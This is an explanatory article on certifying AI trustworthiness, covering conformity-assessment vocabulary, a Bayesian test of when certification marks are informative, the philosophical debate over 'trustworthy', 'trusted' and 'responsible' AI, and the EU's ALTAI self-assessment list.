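# Whether the Trustworthiness of AI Systems Can Be Certified

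## What it means to certify an AI system

In certification, an independent body examines a product, process or organisation against stated criteria and confirms in writing that it meets them. Factories, food producers and data centres have long sought certification. Governments, standards bodies and companies now extend the idea to artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that ranks job applicants, reads medical scans or answers questions in ordinary language. They call such systems "trustworthy", "trusted" or "responsible", and offer checklists, audits, seals and certificates to support these claims.

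Demand for certification arises because outsiders can rarely look inside AI systems. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, compare the result to what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons". Buyers cannot tell a good system from a bad one that is marketed the same way, so they discount every claim equally, and a developer that pays for safety work cannot charge more for it. They propose independent certification as a remedy. The NTIA, a US government agency, also wrote in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that voluntary certification could help people navigate the AI market if the schemes were rigorous and independent enough.

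That is a large "if". It depends partly on what the word "trustworthy" means and partly on what the certifier did before signing.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliability

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on someone or something for a purpose, and trustworthiness is the property of being worthy of that reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* draws this distinction, and trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. People trust swindlers, and an honest mechanic without customers is trustworthy though nobody trusts him. CSIRO's *RAI Certification*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, says that an AI system can likewise be trustworthy without its users trusting it. Showing that a certificate makes people more confident in a system therefore does not show that the certificate is accurate.

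Trustworthiness requires more than reliability. A person who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed if it breaks, but she has no grounds to feel betrayed, as she might if a friend had promised to wake her and not bothered. Most philosophers therefore treat trust as reliance "plus some extra factor", in Katherine Hawley's phrase, but they disagree about what that factor is. Some say it is goodwill towards the person who trusts; Hawley says it is a commitment. On several of these views, a machine can be reliable but never trustworthy, because it has no will to be good or bad.

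Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think such accounts rely too heavily on human psychology. In their view, artefacts have obligations that come from their function, and an AI system is trustworthy to the degree that it has a strong disposition to fulfil them. One of their examples is a cancer-detection program with a design flaw that prevents it from recognising the simplest, most common tumours. The program may work exactly as designed on every scan, and in that sense be perfectly reliable. But it is not a trustworthy cancer detector, because finding common tumours is what a cancer detector is for. This matters for certification because an examiner who tested the program against its design documents would pass it.

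Trust is also usually limited to particular tasks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of trusting a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after one's daughter. Similarly, a program might deserve to be relied on as a second reader of scans, with a radiologist checking its output, but not as the only reader. A claim that an AI system is trustworthy is therefore incomplete unless it names the task.

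Engineers have a definition that avoids the argument about motives. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the two main international standards organisations, defines the word as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". This is easier to work with, but it makes verifiability part of trustworthiness. A system that met every expectation in a way nobody could check would not count as trustworthy, although in the ordinary sense it would be trustworthy but unproven. The definition also doesn't specify whose expectations count, and an employer who buys hiring software may want quite different things from it than an applicant it rejects.

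### From criterion to certificate

Most of the technical terms come from another vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020). It uses the term "conformity assessment" for any demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements.

A *criterion* (the standard's term is "specified requirement") is a stated condition that a system or an organisation must meet. It can be detailed, such as "the program misses no more than 5% of tumours on this set of scans", or general, such as "the provider manages risks appropriately". General criteria leave much more to the examiner's judgement, so two honest examiners may reach opposite conclusions.

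A *checklist* is a list of questions to answer or criteria to tick off. Filling one in may prompt useful thought, but by itself it doesn't require evidence or an outsider. An *audit* requires the auditor to gather evidence about the thing being examined and evaluate it objectively against requirements set beforehand. Either insiders or outsiders can conduct an audit, and the resulting finding can be unfavorable.

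Before a certificate is issued, someone reviews whether the evidence was adequate and decides whether it demonstrates that the requirements are met. ISO/IEC calls the statement issued after this decision an attestation. An attestation that a provider issues about its own product is a *declaration*, or self-declaration. Whether a declaration deserves weight comparable to a certificate's is disputed under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. An attestation issued by an independent third party is *certification*, which the standard defines as "third-party attestation related to an object of conformity assessment". The standard also notes that the assurance from certification does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee.

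Like certification, *accreditation* is a third-party attestation, but its subject is the certifier. An accreditation body formally confirms that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of work. This does not mean that the products it certifies have passed a second examination. ISO's public guide, *Conformity assessment*, explains that ISO writes standards and does not certify anyone.

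Certifiers compare things with criteria, so somebody has to write the criteria first. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a British government advisory body, interviewed experts from fields including aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices for *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023). In many fields, certification was among the last parts of the system to mature, after principles, standards and testing methods. AI certifiers are often trying to develop all four at the same time.

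A first-party assessment is done by the provider, or by a consultant acting on its behalf and under its control. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a hospital testing software before buying it, a consumer group, or a regulator that protects consumers. A third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

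The ISO/IEC definition of independence is freedom from another organisation's control or authority. Freiberger and Buchmann (2024), in *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, cite a stricter definition from research on audits, in which a third-party auditor has no obligation or contractual relationship to the audit's target. A certifier whom the developer hires and pays can meet the ISO/IEC definition but not the stricter one. Readers cannot tell from the word "independent" on a certificate which definition applies.

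### What the certificate is about

ISO/IEC lists many possible objects of assessment, including products, processes, services, data, designs, claims, persons and organisations. For AI, the most important distinction is between an organisation's processes, a system's measured behaviour, and a single narrow claim.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans. A certifier might check whether the company has put someone in charge of incident reports, reviews its risks every year and keeps records of changes. It would then issue a *management-system certificate*, which covers how the company runs itself. *What is certification?* (2021), from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which closed at the start of 2026, notes that people associate certification mostly with management-system standards, such as ISO 14001 for environmental management. A different certifier might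 run the software on 2,000 scans the developer had never seen and certify that it found at least 95% of the tumours. A third might confirm only that the company did not train the software on patients' scans without their consent.

Any of these statements can be true while the others are false. Good management doesn't guarantee a good detector, and a chaotic company can build one that works but fail to notice when it stops working. The consent claim is unrelated to how well the detector finds tumours.

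Papakonstantinou and colleagues use cars to illustrate the gap between process and result. Good manufacturing practice is a reason to expect a safe car, but buyers also depend on tests of the finished car and records of what happens once it is on the road. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to examine AI systems in the same way, by looking at how they affect people where they are used. Scores on a test set are better evidence of those effects than an organisation chart is, but they do not measure the effects themselves. The tumour software could do very well on 2,000 scans and still help no patients if the radiologists at a busy hospital had learned to dismiss its warnings.

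Narrow claims can be checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used to train a model. An examiner with the company's records can determine whether that figure is correct. But a buyer who sees "independently verified" beside a product's name may think the whole product was verified when only one claim about it was.

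### When a mark tells the reader anything

Many people who see a certification mark will never read the criteria behind it, but they still need to know how much more confident the mark should make them. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to derive the condition under which a seal should raise confidence, and then tested it on real website seals.

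Let T mean that a system is trustworthy for the purpose in question, U that it is untrustworthy, and M that it carries the mark. P(T) is the share of trustworthy systems on the market, and P(M | T) is the probability that a system has the mark given that it is trustworthy. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a marked system is trustworthy:

P(T | M) = P(M | T) × P(T) / P(M)

Marks come from both groups, so the denominator is

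P(M) = P(M | T) × P(T) + P(M | U) × P(U)

The mark should raise a reader's confidence only if P(T | M) is greater than P(T). Dividing both sides of that inequality by P(T) leaves P(M | T) > P(M), or, written out,

P(M | T) > P(M | T) × P(T) + P(M | U) × P(U)

Now subtract P(M | T) × P(T) from both sides. Because 1 − P(T) is just P(U), what remains is P(M | T) × P(U) > P(M | U) × P(U), and P(U) cancels:

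P(M | T) > P(M | U)

Trustworthy systems must get the mark more often than untrustworthy ones do. A mark that meets this condition is an *informative mark*. (The algebra assumes that both kinds of system exist. If every system were trustworthy, no mark could add anything.)

Suppose 700 of 1,000 systems are trustworthy. If 60% of the trustworthy systems and 20% of the untrustworthy ones get the mark, then 420 trustworthy and 60 untrustworthy systems are marked, so 87.5% of marked systems are trustworthy. The table shows how this share changes with the two rates.

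| Trustworthy systems that get the mark | Untrustworthy systems that get the mark | Probability that a marked system is trustworthy | Probability that an unmarked system is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (420 of 700) | 20% (60 of 300) | 87.5% | 54% |
| 60% (420 of 700) | 60% (180 of 300) | 70% | 70% |
| 30% (210 of 700) | 60% (180 of 300) | 54% | 80% |

If trustworthy and untrustworthy systems receive the mark at equal rates, it gives the reader no information, and a reader who starts out 70% confident that a system is trustworthy should remain so after seeing the mark. If 30% of trustworthy systems and 60% of untrustworthy ones receive it, the mark is evidence against trustworthiness, and a buyer would do better to choose systems without it.

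That last case can arise without a corrupt certifier, because the rates depend on both who applies and who passes. Suppose 30% of trustworthy developers apply, because the others already have a good reputation, while 60% of untrustworthy developers apply because they need one. A certifier that approves everybody then produces exactly the bottom row. Even if the certifier rejects a third of the untrustworthy applicants and none of the others, the rates become 30% and 40%, so untrustworthy developers are still more likely to have the mark. The certifier has to reject more than half of the untrustworthy applicants before the mark is evidence of trustworthiness.

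A mark can also be accurate but uninformative. If the criteria only repeat what the law already requires of everyone, nearly every system will meet them, so good and bad systems will earn the mark at similar rates.

Even when a mark is informative, a marked system may still be unlikely to be trustworthy if few systems are trustworthy to begin with. At the favourable rates, 60% of trustworthy systems and 20% of untrustworthy ones receive the mark. If only 20% of all systems are trustworthy, a marked system has about a 43% probability of being trustworthy. This is more than double the initial 20%, but a buyer should probably still reject the system.

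The right-hand column of the table shows that when a mark is informative, its absence is informative too. In the top row, an unmarked system is a much worse prospect than the average system. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) reaches the related conclusion that, in markets where sellers seek certification to signal their quality, certification informs buyers even when sellers don't use it.

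All this assumes that somebody can estimate the two rates, but usually nobody has a list of which systems are trustworthy. Edelman shows that an equivalent test is whether certified systems are trustworthy more often than uncertified ones. This is easier to check, but it still requires a measure of trustworthiness that does not come from the certifier. Without one, a reader can only examine the certifier's procedure and judge whether it could plausibly have kept untrustworthy systems out.

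### Four questions to ask of a certificate

A certificate should state what the assessor checked, the criteria applied and the intended use. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which readers draw the wrong conclusion about the whole from an auditor's correct findings about one part. For example, a company may run a well-guarded public chatbot alongside internal tools with far wider permissions. An accurate report on the chatbot would then be a misleading guide to the company.

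**Who checked it?** The assessor may be the provider, a customer or an outsider. This question also covers who paid for the assessment, who chose the criteria, and whether anyone had accredited the assessor for this kind of work.

An examiner who can only question a system and read its answers will learn less than one who can read internal records and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits of companies at the forefront of AI. At the lowest level, auditors typically spend a few weeks testing one system from outside, with limited internal information, and take the company's statements largely at face value. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but not differences between the company's documented practices and what its staff do. At the next level, they spend months on the audit, interview staff in several departments and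 repeat some of the company's own tests, which lets them catch a developer that has published only its flattering results. They could still miss a system that the company never told them about.

AI systems change often, which can limit how long a certification result holds. A provider may retrain the model, connect it to a new tool or loosen a filter. Brundage and colleagues think that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, so they want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to treat the finding as lapsed once an important assumption fails. The older ISO/IEC vocabulary uses the term *surveillance* for repeating the assessment to keep a certificate valid, and it provides for suspending or withdrawing a certificate when the requirements are no longer met. An expiry date does less because it only limits how old a certificate can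 get, and a provider can replace the model the day after the certificate is issued.

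## The dispute over "trustworthy", "trusted" and "responsible" AI

The phrase "trustworthy AI" became common after a European committee adopted it. In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it for two documents, a set of ethics guidelines and a set of recommendations on policy and investment, as Smuha (2019) recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, could not find where the phrase came from, but links its spread to the group's first draft of the guidelines, from December 2018.

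The group received more than 500 comments on that draft and presented the final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), on 8 April 2019. Under the Guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. The group also drew up seven more detailed requirements, which cover subjects including human oversight, privacy and accountability.

The European Commission's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) made trustworthy AI its goal on the grounds that people will get the full benefit of AI only if they can trust it. From the start, then, the word "trustworthy" named a standard for systems to meet and was also supposed to make people willing to use them. Researchers at IZEW, the ethics centre of the University of Tübingen, found that most AI guidelines treat trust as a means to other things, such as realising AI's potential for society, and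 that they do not distinguish between trust in people, in institutions and in technology.

### The charge of "conceptual nonsense"

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and one of the expert group's 52 members, criticized the Guidelines in a newspaper article the week they appeared. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints long extracts. Metzinger called the text a compromise he was not proud of, though still "the best in the world on the subject". But he thought its guiding idea, trustworthy AI, was "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also thought the phrase was used to develop future markets, and that ethics debates served as decoration for an investment strategy.

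Freiman separates these two complaints. They need different evidence, because industry could have promoted a meaningful phrase for bad reasons, or a committee could have adopted a meaningless one in good faith. Metzinger's own example raises a third problem. He wrote that if an untrustworthy company or government gets hold of good, robust AI, it can behave unethically more effectively. An examiner could accurately certify such a system's performance without making the people it is used on any safer.

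The charge that "trustworthy AI" is nonsense differs from the claim that AI systems are untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), who reject the charge, explain the difference in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. A swindler is untrustworthy, so it makes sense to ask whether a swindler deserves trust. Critics like Metzinger think the question makes no sense for a machine, just as it makes no sense to ask what colour a number is.

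Metzinger asserts this with little argument. Ryan (2020) gives an argument in *In AI We Trust*, starting from what the main philosophical theories of trust have in common. If Anna trusts Ben to do something, she is confident that he will do it, she thinks he is competent to do it, and she is vulnerable if he doesn't. All three conditions can also hold between a person and a machine. A passenger in a self-driving car may be confident that it will reach her destination, think it competent to drive there, and get hurt if it fails.

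The theories differ over what else trust requires. On the *rational* account, it requires nothing else, because trust is a prediction about what Ben will do and his reasons don't matter. On the *affective* account, Anna also expects Ben to act out of goodwill and to be moved by the thought that she is counting on him. On the *normative* account, she expects him to do what he ought to do, and she can rightly blame him if he lets her down. Only the affective and normative accounts allow that Ben could betray Anna and not just disappoint her.

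Ryan argues that AI fails the affective test because nothing matters to it. Programmers can make a system respond as a caring person would, but it isn't moved by anyone's reliance on it. He says AI also fails the normative test because it can't bear moral responsibility. It easily passes the rational test, but Ryan thinks the rational account describes mere reliance rather than trust. He borrows an example from the philosopher N. N. Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour, so the rational account implies that they can trust him. Ryan sees this as a reason to reject the account, because such an employer could disappoint the women but not betray them.

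He concludes that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, and that the field should talk about "reliable AI" and save "trustworthy" for people and organisations. Users of the auction site eBay, for example, rely on its algorithms and trust the company. (Simion and Kelp, who derive a system's obligations from its function, would reject the premise that only beings with motives or moral responsibility can be trustworthy.)

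Ryan restricts the argument to "narrow" AI, which does specific or limited tasks. Today's general-purpose systems fit that description poorly, so extending the conclusion to them requires a separate argument that nothing matters to them either and that they can't be responsible for what they do.

An auditor could document how the employer in the example treats his staff and what penalties he faces, but could hardly document his goodwill. If trustworthiness requires goodwill, then nobody can certify a company as trustworthy either, even though the people in it could have goodwill. An auditor has more to check under the normative account, because there are records of whether a company has accepted liability for harm and whether a named person has to answer for it.

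Responsibility is also Ryan's main practical worry. Some philosophers argue that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does, because nobody has enough control over it. Ryan thinks this lets manufacturers off too lightly. It would be absurd for a manufacturer to blame a self-driving car's autonomy for a crash caused by a fault in its software, but calling the car trustworthy makes that excuse a little easier to make.

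### "Responsible AI" and the same objection

Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, and Cansu Canca, a philosopher, prefer the label "responsible AI". They explained why in an interview for *What is the Difference Between AI Ethics, Responsible AI, and Trustworthy AI?* (Lynch, 2022), when both were at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI. Baeza-Yates argued that "trustworthy AI" humanises the system and implies that it is dependable. Because AI does not always work, he said, asking users to trust it is misleading. He compared the label to selling tickets for "trustworthy aviation" a hundred years ago, and said the adjective would have worried him because something that works doesn't need it.

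Canca objected that the phrase points developers at the wrong goal. In Canca's view, trust is a feeling that a good system may eventually produce in its users, and developers should concentrate on the system. Otherwise they skip the hard work of building ethics into it and leave the burden with the user. Technology and Society's *AI vs "AI"* makes the similar but more sarcastic point that if makers have decided their systems deserve trust, people who don't trust them must be at fault.

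Canca's point seems stronger than the aviation joke. Aircraft also fail sometimes, yet regulators certify them as airworthy without misleading anyone, because the certificate is based on detailed criteria. Occasional failure is a reason to state how often a system fails and at what, but not to avoid every word of approval.

Baeza-Yates and Canca both admitted that "responsible AI" is imperfect too. Baeza-Yates said that responsibility is also a human trait, but that the law has extended it to institutions, and he uses the word in that sense. Canca called the label shorthand for responsible development and use. The responsibility always lies with the people who design the systems and with the structures they work in.

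Baeza-Yates (2026) repeated most of this in *Responsible AI & AI Governance*, his slides for a February 2026 workshop at the US National Academies. He argued that trust, like ethics and justice, is a human trait, that it is odd to trust something that doesn't always work, and that the label puts the burden on the user. He added that systems do not need to be perfect, although people seem to want them to be better than humans. The slides omit the argument about law and institutions, though he may have made it aloud. They do set out what responsible AI should involve, from an impact assessment when a system is only an idea, through testing and monitoring, to accountability when it causes harm. Most of these are things people do, so an examiner would look for records of whether they did them.

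The preference for "responsible" depends on the legal argument that a company can be called responsible because courts can order it to pay damages. That argument applies to companies, but the label describes AI. If "responsible AI" is acceptable as shorthand for responsible people, then "trustworthy AI" could be shorthand for trustworthy people, and Ryan himself accepts that people can trust organisations. Canca conceded that readers might take "responsible AI" to mean that the AI bears some responsibility.

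Some philosophers therefore object to both labels. They argue that putting a moral word for agents in front of "AI" invites the public to treat software as an agent, and that most people will never read the policy behind the phrase. They expect several harms. A user who feels betrayed by a chatbot may not think to blame the company that cut corners on it. Companies that want trust have a reason to make products seem more human, because studies often find that people trust human-like systems more. And because betrayal hurts more than disappointment, the label makes a machine's breakdown more painful than it needs to be.

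They would instead describe the technology with plain words such as "reliable", "safe", "explainable" and "sustainable", and ask people and institutions to be trustworthy or responsible *about* AI. They approve of the title of President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, which refers to the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use" of AI, but the order's text uses the phrase "trustworthy AI systems" four times.

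These critics concede that their worry about the harm the labels do is speculative, and they knew of no empirical test of how the phrases themselves affect readers. They argue that changing the wording is so easy that a plausible risk of harm is reason enough to do it. That argument is fair for a committee choosing the title of its next report, but less clearly so for laws, standards and certificates that already use these labels.

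A public body might reply that it is only using the language of ordinary people, who already think of AI as something like a person, but the evidence for that is mixed. In experiments, people explain a robot's behaviour with the same concepts they use for a human's. But they return favours to an AI less readily than to a human stranger, and the brain regions involved in thinking about other minds respond less to a robot than to a person. People may not have one consistent view. For example, someone can say that a driverless car "made a mistake", believe that mistakes require intentions, and deny that the car has any.

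### The case for keeping "trustworthy"

Zanotti and colleagues accept much of the critics' argument. They agree that current AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations, and that if trustworthiness required these things, "trustworthy AI" would be a category mistake. They also agree that it is hard to distinguish trust from reliance on the rational account, which they call *epistemic*. One version of that account uses monitoring to distinguish them, so that a doctor merely relies on a diagnostic program while she is still checking its performance, and trusts it once she stops. Zanotti and colleagues doubt that this difference is enough.

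Zanotti and colleagues do not expect comparing definitions to settle the matter, because philosophers disagree about both what trust is and which relationships are examples of it. They ask instead what the notion of trustworthy AI is for. Accuracy and resistance to attack fall under only one of the seven requirements in the Guidelines, and Zanotti and colleagues argue that the point of the word "trustworthy" is to cover the other six.

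Zanotti and colleagues think "reliable" is too narrow a word for the concerns raised by software that detects skin cancer from images. In tests, such systems have matched or beaten doctors, yet some perform significantly worse on dark skin. The systems are also opaque, so a doctor may be unable to find out why the program classified a mole as harmless. If the classification was wrong, somebody has to decide who is responsible and how far the treatment plan should have depended on it.

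Their solution is to recognise two kinds of trust, one between humans and one between humans and AI systems. Both require an ethical element as well as reliability, and both matter where someone is vulnerable and can't be sure of the outcome. A man who climbs a rickety ladder while his colleague Jessie holds it is taking a risk, but Jessie's moral obligation not to let him fall gives him some assurance beyond her record of holding ladders. With an AI system, fairness, transparency and human oversight are supposed to give comparable assurance.

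They expect the objection that this merely stretches the word. They agree that it would if trust in AI had to follow the model of trust between people, but they reject that assumption. They also don't want a separate kind of trust for lifts and thermostats. In their view, AI differs from those because it takes part in high-stakes decisions and acts with considerable autonomy, often in ways nobody can inspect.

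The ladder comparison is the weak point. Jessie's obligation gives assurance because it binds Jessie, who can recognise it and act on it. A fairness constraint is a feature somebody put in a program, and it doesn't bind the program in that way. It may not work, and the next update may remove it, so the assurance has to come from the people who built it and from whoever checks that it still works. On this point, Zanotti and colleagues are closer to Ryan than their title suggests.

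They also consider widening "reliance" to include ethical demands, which would make "trustworthy" unnecessary, but object that this might encourage developers to treat ethics as something to settle in the design, and so take responsibility away from humans. Ryan objects to "trustworthy" for the same reason. Each side fears that the other's term will let developers avoid responsibility, but neither offers evidence about how developers behave under either label.

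Freiman sympathises with the critics but thinks they have lost the argument over usage. The phrase "trustworthy AI" is already widespread, the community that uses it is too large to follow philosophers' advice, and correcting people would waste limited resources. He would rather scholars studied whether the people and institutions behind AI deserve trust, and paid attention to distrust, which can reveal shifts in power that official language hides. Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong, whose work he surveys, are sceptical of attempts to sell trustworthy AI "as a ready-made label or brand", and think standardisation can hardly satisfy the moral side of trust unless the public is involved.

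### Trusted without being trustworthy

The word "trusted" appears in the names of many AI products and programmes, often as if it meant the same as "trustworthy". In computer security, a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, the rules about who may see or change what. A hospital's login server is trusted in this sense because an intruder who takes it over can read every patient's file, however well the rest of the network is built. The server is trusted because so much depends on it, whether it is well made or insecure. Engineers therefore try to have as few trusted components as they can. An AI agent that can make payments from a company's account became trusted in this sense when somebody gave it access.

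In everyday English, calling a system "trusted" means only that people trust it. Hasselbalch and Søe, writing for the organisation DataEthics, note that people may trust systems that are not trustworthy.

Zanotti (2025), in *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted*, argues that much of the debate about AI ethics ends up being about whether people trust AI systems, when it should be about whether the systems deserve trust. He holds that actual trust should not be the goal of responsible design, deployment or assessment, partly because it depends on context and on non-rational factors that may have little to do with how trustworthy the system is. A warm voice or a familiar logo, for example, could raise trust without making the system more trustworthy. This fits his earlier defence of "trustworthy" as a standard for systems and their use.

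*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) describes an assumption behind many frameworks: once developers have met a list of requirements, people are expected to trust the system. This overlooks the psychological question of whether they will and the normative question of whether they should. A patient with dark skin who has read about the failures of skin-cancer software has a reason to hesitate that meeting the requirements may not remove.

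AlgorithmWatch's *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* suggests that one thing that distinguishes trust is a willingness to rely on others without being able, or needing, to check what they do. A certificate meant to produce trust lets people stop checking because someone else has checked. This saves effort, and most buyers have no alternative because they couldn't test the software themselves. But it moves their trust from the developer to the certifier, and it does harm if they stop watching a system that has changed since the test.

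### What each word commits a certificate to

Suppose a hospital receives a certificate for skin-cancer software. What the examiner should have done depends on the word printed on it.

| Word on the certificate | What the claim is about | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | The machine's behaviour at a stated task | Test results on images like those the hospital will use |
| Trustworthy, as Zanotti and colleagues use it | The machine's behaviour and the way people design and use it | Results for different groups of patients, information about how it reaches its outputs, arrangements for oversight |
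| Trusted, in everyday English | The attitude of doctors and patients | Surveys, or observation of what they do with its advice |
| Trusted, in computer security | The machine's place in a larger system | An analysis of what would go wrong if it failed |
| Responsible, or trustworthy about AI | The conduct of the developer and the hospital | Records of decisions, named people in charge, handling of complaints, acceptance of liability |

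Part of the dispute is verbal, in that swapping the words would not change what an examiner does. Ryan agrees with Zanotti and colleagues that the AI systems they discuss have no goodwill, that reliability is necessary, and that humans must remain responsible. If both sides gave an examiner the same list of criteria, one titled "reliable AI" and the other "trustworthy AI", the examiner would run the same tests, read the same files and reach the same findings. The title is still worth choosing carefully, because it could mislead a reader who never saw the list.

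Certification criteria that measure only overall performance can hide poor performance for a particular group. Suppose an examiner tests skin cancer detection software on 1,000 images of cancers, 950 on light skin and 50 on dark skin. The software finds 912 of the cancers on light skin (96%) and 30 of those on dark skin (60%), for a total of 942 (94.2%). A certificate of reliability with a 90% threshold would be accurate, but it would hide the fact that the software misses two in five cancers in patients with dark skin.

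A defender of "reliable" can answer that the examiner should have required 90% accuracy for each group, in which case the software would have failed on reliability alone. That answer works for this case and probably for much of what people call fairness, but not for oversight. Accuracy figures, however finely they are broken down, don't show whether a doctor has the time and authority to overrule the program.

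Certifying a machine also involves different work from certifying the people behind it. Metzinger's unethical company with an excellent system would pass an examination of the system but fail one of the company. Someone who insists that only people can be trustworthy has a reason to examine the company, but the software still needs testing, because a well-run company can build a poor detector.

Measuring success by users' confidence would have worse effects. An examiner would count a friendlier interface as an improvement even if the detector had not changed, and would count a doctor's justified doubts as a defect. Surveys of trust are useful if someone compares them with the software's performance. They can show that doctors follow the software most readily in the cases it gets wrong.

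Finally, somebody has to answer for the system when it fails. Almost everyone in the dispute, whichever adjective they prefer, wants that to be a person or an institution. A certificate can name them and list what they have agreed to do, such as investigating complaints, compensating patients or withdrawing the product. If it names only the software, a patient whose cancer the software missed still has to find out whether to turn to the developer, the hospital or the certifier.

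## The European assessment list for trustworthy AI

The European guidelines of 2019 name seven requirements for trustworthy AI, but a software team cannot tell from a word like "transparency" what to do. The Commission's expert group (AI HLEG) therefore broke the requirements down into questions that an organisation can ask about its own system. It published them on 17 July 2020 as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham report in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023) that more than 350 participants took part in the trial of an earlier version.

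The list is voluntary, and organisations that use it may skip questions or add their own. *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (Inside Global Tech, 2020) pointed out that there was not yet a scheme for companies to signal that they had followed the list. The expert group also states that it does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements.

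The table gives one question for each requirement, in shortened form.

| Requirement | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Is there a "stop button" or another way to abort an operation safely? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Did you attack your own system to find its weaknesses? |
| Privacy and data governance | Can people flag privacy problems with the system? |
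| Transparency | Can you trace which data the system used for a particular decision? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Did you consult the affected communities about the right definition of fairness? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Could the system cause workers to lose skills? |
| Accountability | Can independent third parties audit the system? |

Most of the questions are yes-or-no questions. AI HLEG recommends that they be answered by a team of developers, data scientists, purchasing staff, lawyers, managers and the people who will work with the system. Team members can come from inside or outside the organisation. Before starting, the team should assess how the system affects fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination. Radclyffe and colleagues criticise ALTAI because a bad result in this assessment does not affect the score.

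The score comes from a web version of the list. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023) applied it to three European pilot projects in health care for older people. The project leaders graded themselves at the end of each section, from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate"). The software then drew a diagram of the results for all seven requirements and listed recommendations.

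The diagram and the recommendations can be inconsistent. The three pilots scored lowest on technical robustness and safety, yet two of them received no recommendations on that subject, while fairness received 43. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* describes another project in which the two lowest-scoring requirements received no recommendations. This may be partly because some questions affect the recommendations and others affect the self-assessed compliance. Users can't easily check because, as Radclyffe and colleagues note, the tool does not show how much each answer counts. Someone who sees only the diagram can't tell from a score what the team did.

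### Three questions about a loan model

Suppose a bank has built a model that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. A loan officer sees the score and decides whether to approve the loan.

Under transparency, the bank has to say whether it has "adequate logging practices" to record what the system decides or recommends. An outsider with access to the bank's computers could quickly confirm whether logs exist, but whether they are adequate is a judgement. If the bank stored every score but not the version of the model that produced it, an engineer might find the logs adequate for spotting faults, while a lawyer for a rejected applicant would not. According to the tool's website, AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group responded to the trial by limiting adjectives that are open to interpretation, but "adequate" remains in this question.

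Under human agency, the bank has to say whether loan officers could come to rely on the system too much. Suppose they follow the score in 97 of 100 cases. They may have stopped thinking, or the score may usually be right. The bank could test this by planting some applications with wrong scores and counting how many the officers catch. Without such a test, its answer is a guess. A follow-up question is whether the bank has procedures against over-reliance, and the bank could truthfully answer yes even if all it had was one slide in a training course.

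Under fairness, the bank has to say whether it considered other definitions of fairness before it chose its own. Nobody outside the bank can check this unless someone kept minutes, and even minutes might show only that the subject came up. An outsider could much more easily check whether the bank consulted the affected communities, by asking them.

ALTAI sets no pass mark for any of these questions. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records the criticism that the list provides no assessment criterion and leaves the assessment to businesses. Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, had this problem when they applied the list to SMIRK, a research prototype that makes a car brake when it detects a pedestrian. They found all the questions on technical robustness and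 safety relevant, but so broad that the developer has to make its own case that its measures are sufficient. They wanted this part of the list to refer to existing safety and security standards, which would give an assessor something definite to compare the system with.

The right answers also depended on the version of the product. Borg and colleagues planned one version of SMIRK that sends driving data to its maker, so that engineers can investigate strange behaviour afterwards, and another with no network connection. The answer to the question about detecting harmful effects could be "yes" for the first version and "no" for the second.

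### Why these items and not others?

ALTAI's items came out of a long consultation, but that does not explain why meeting them should make a system worthy of trust. Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, make this complaint about lists of criteria in general.

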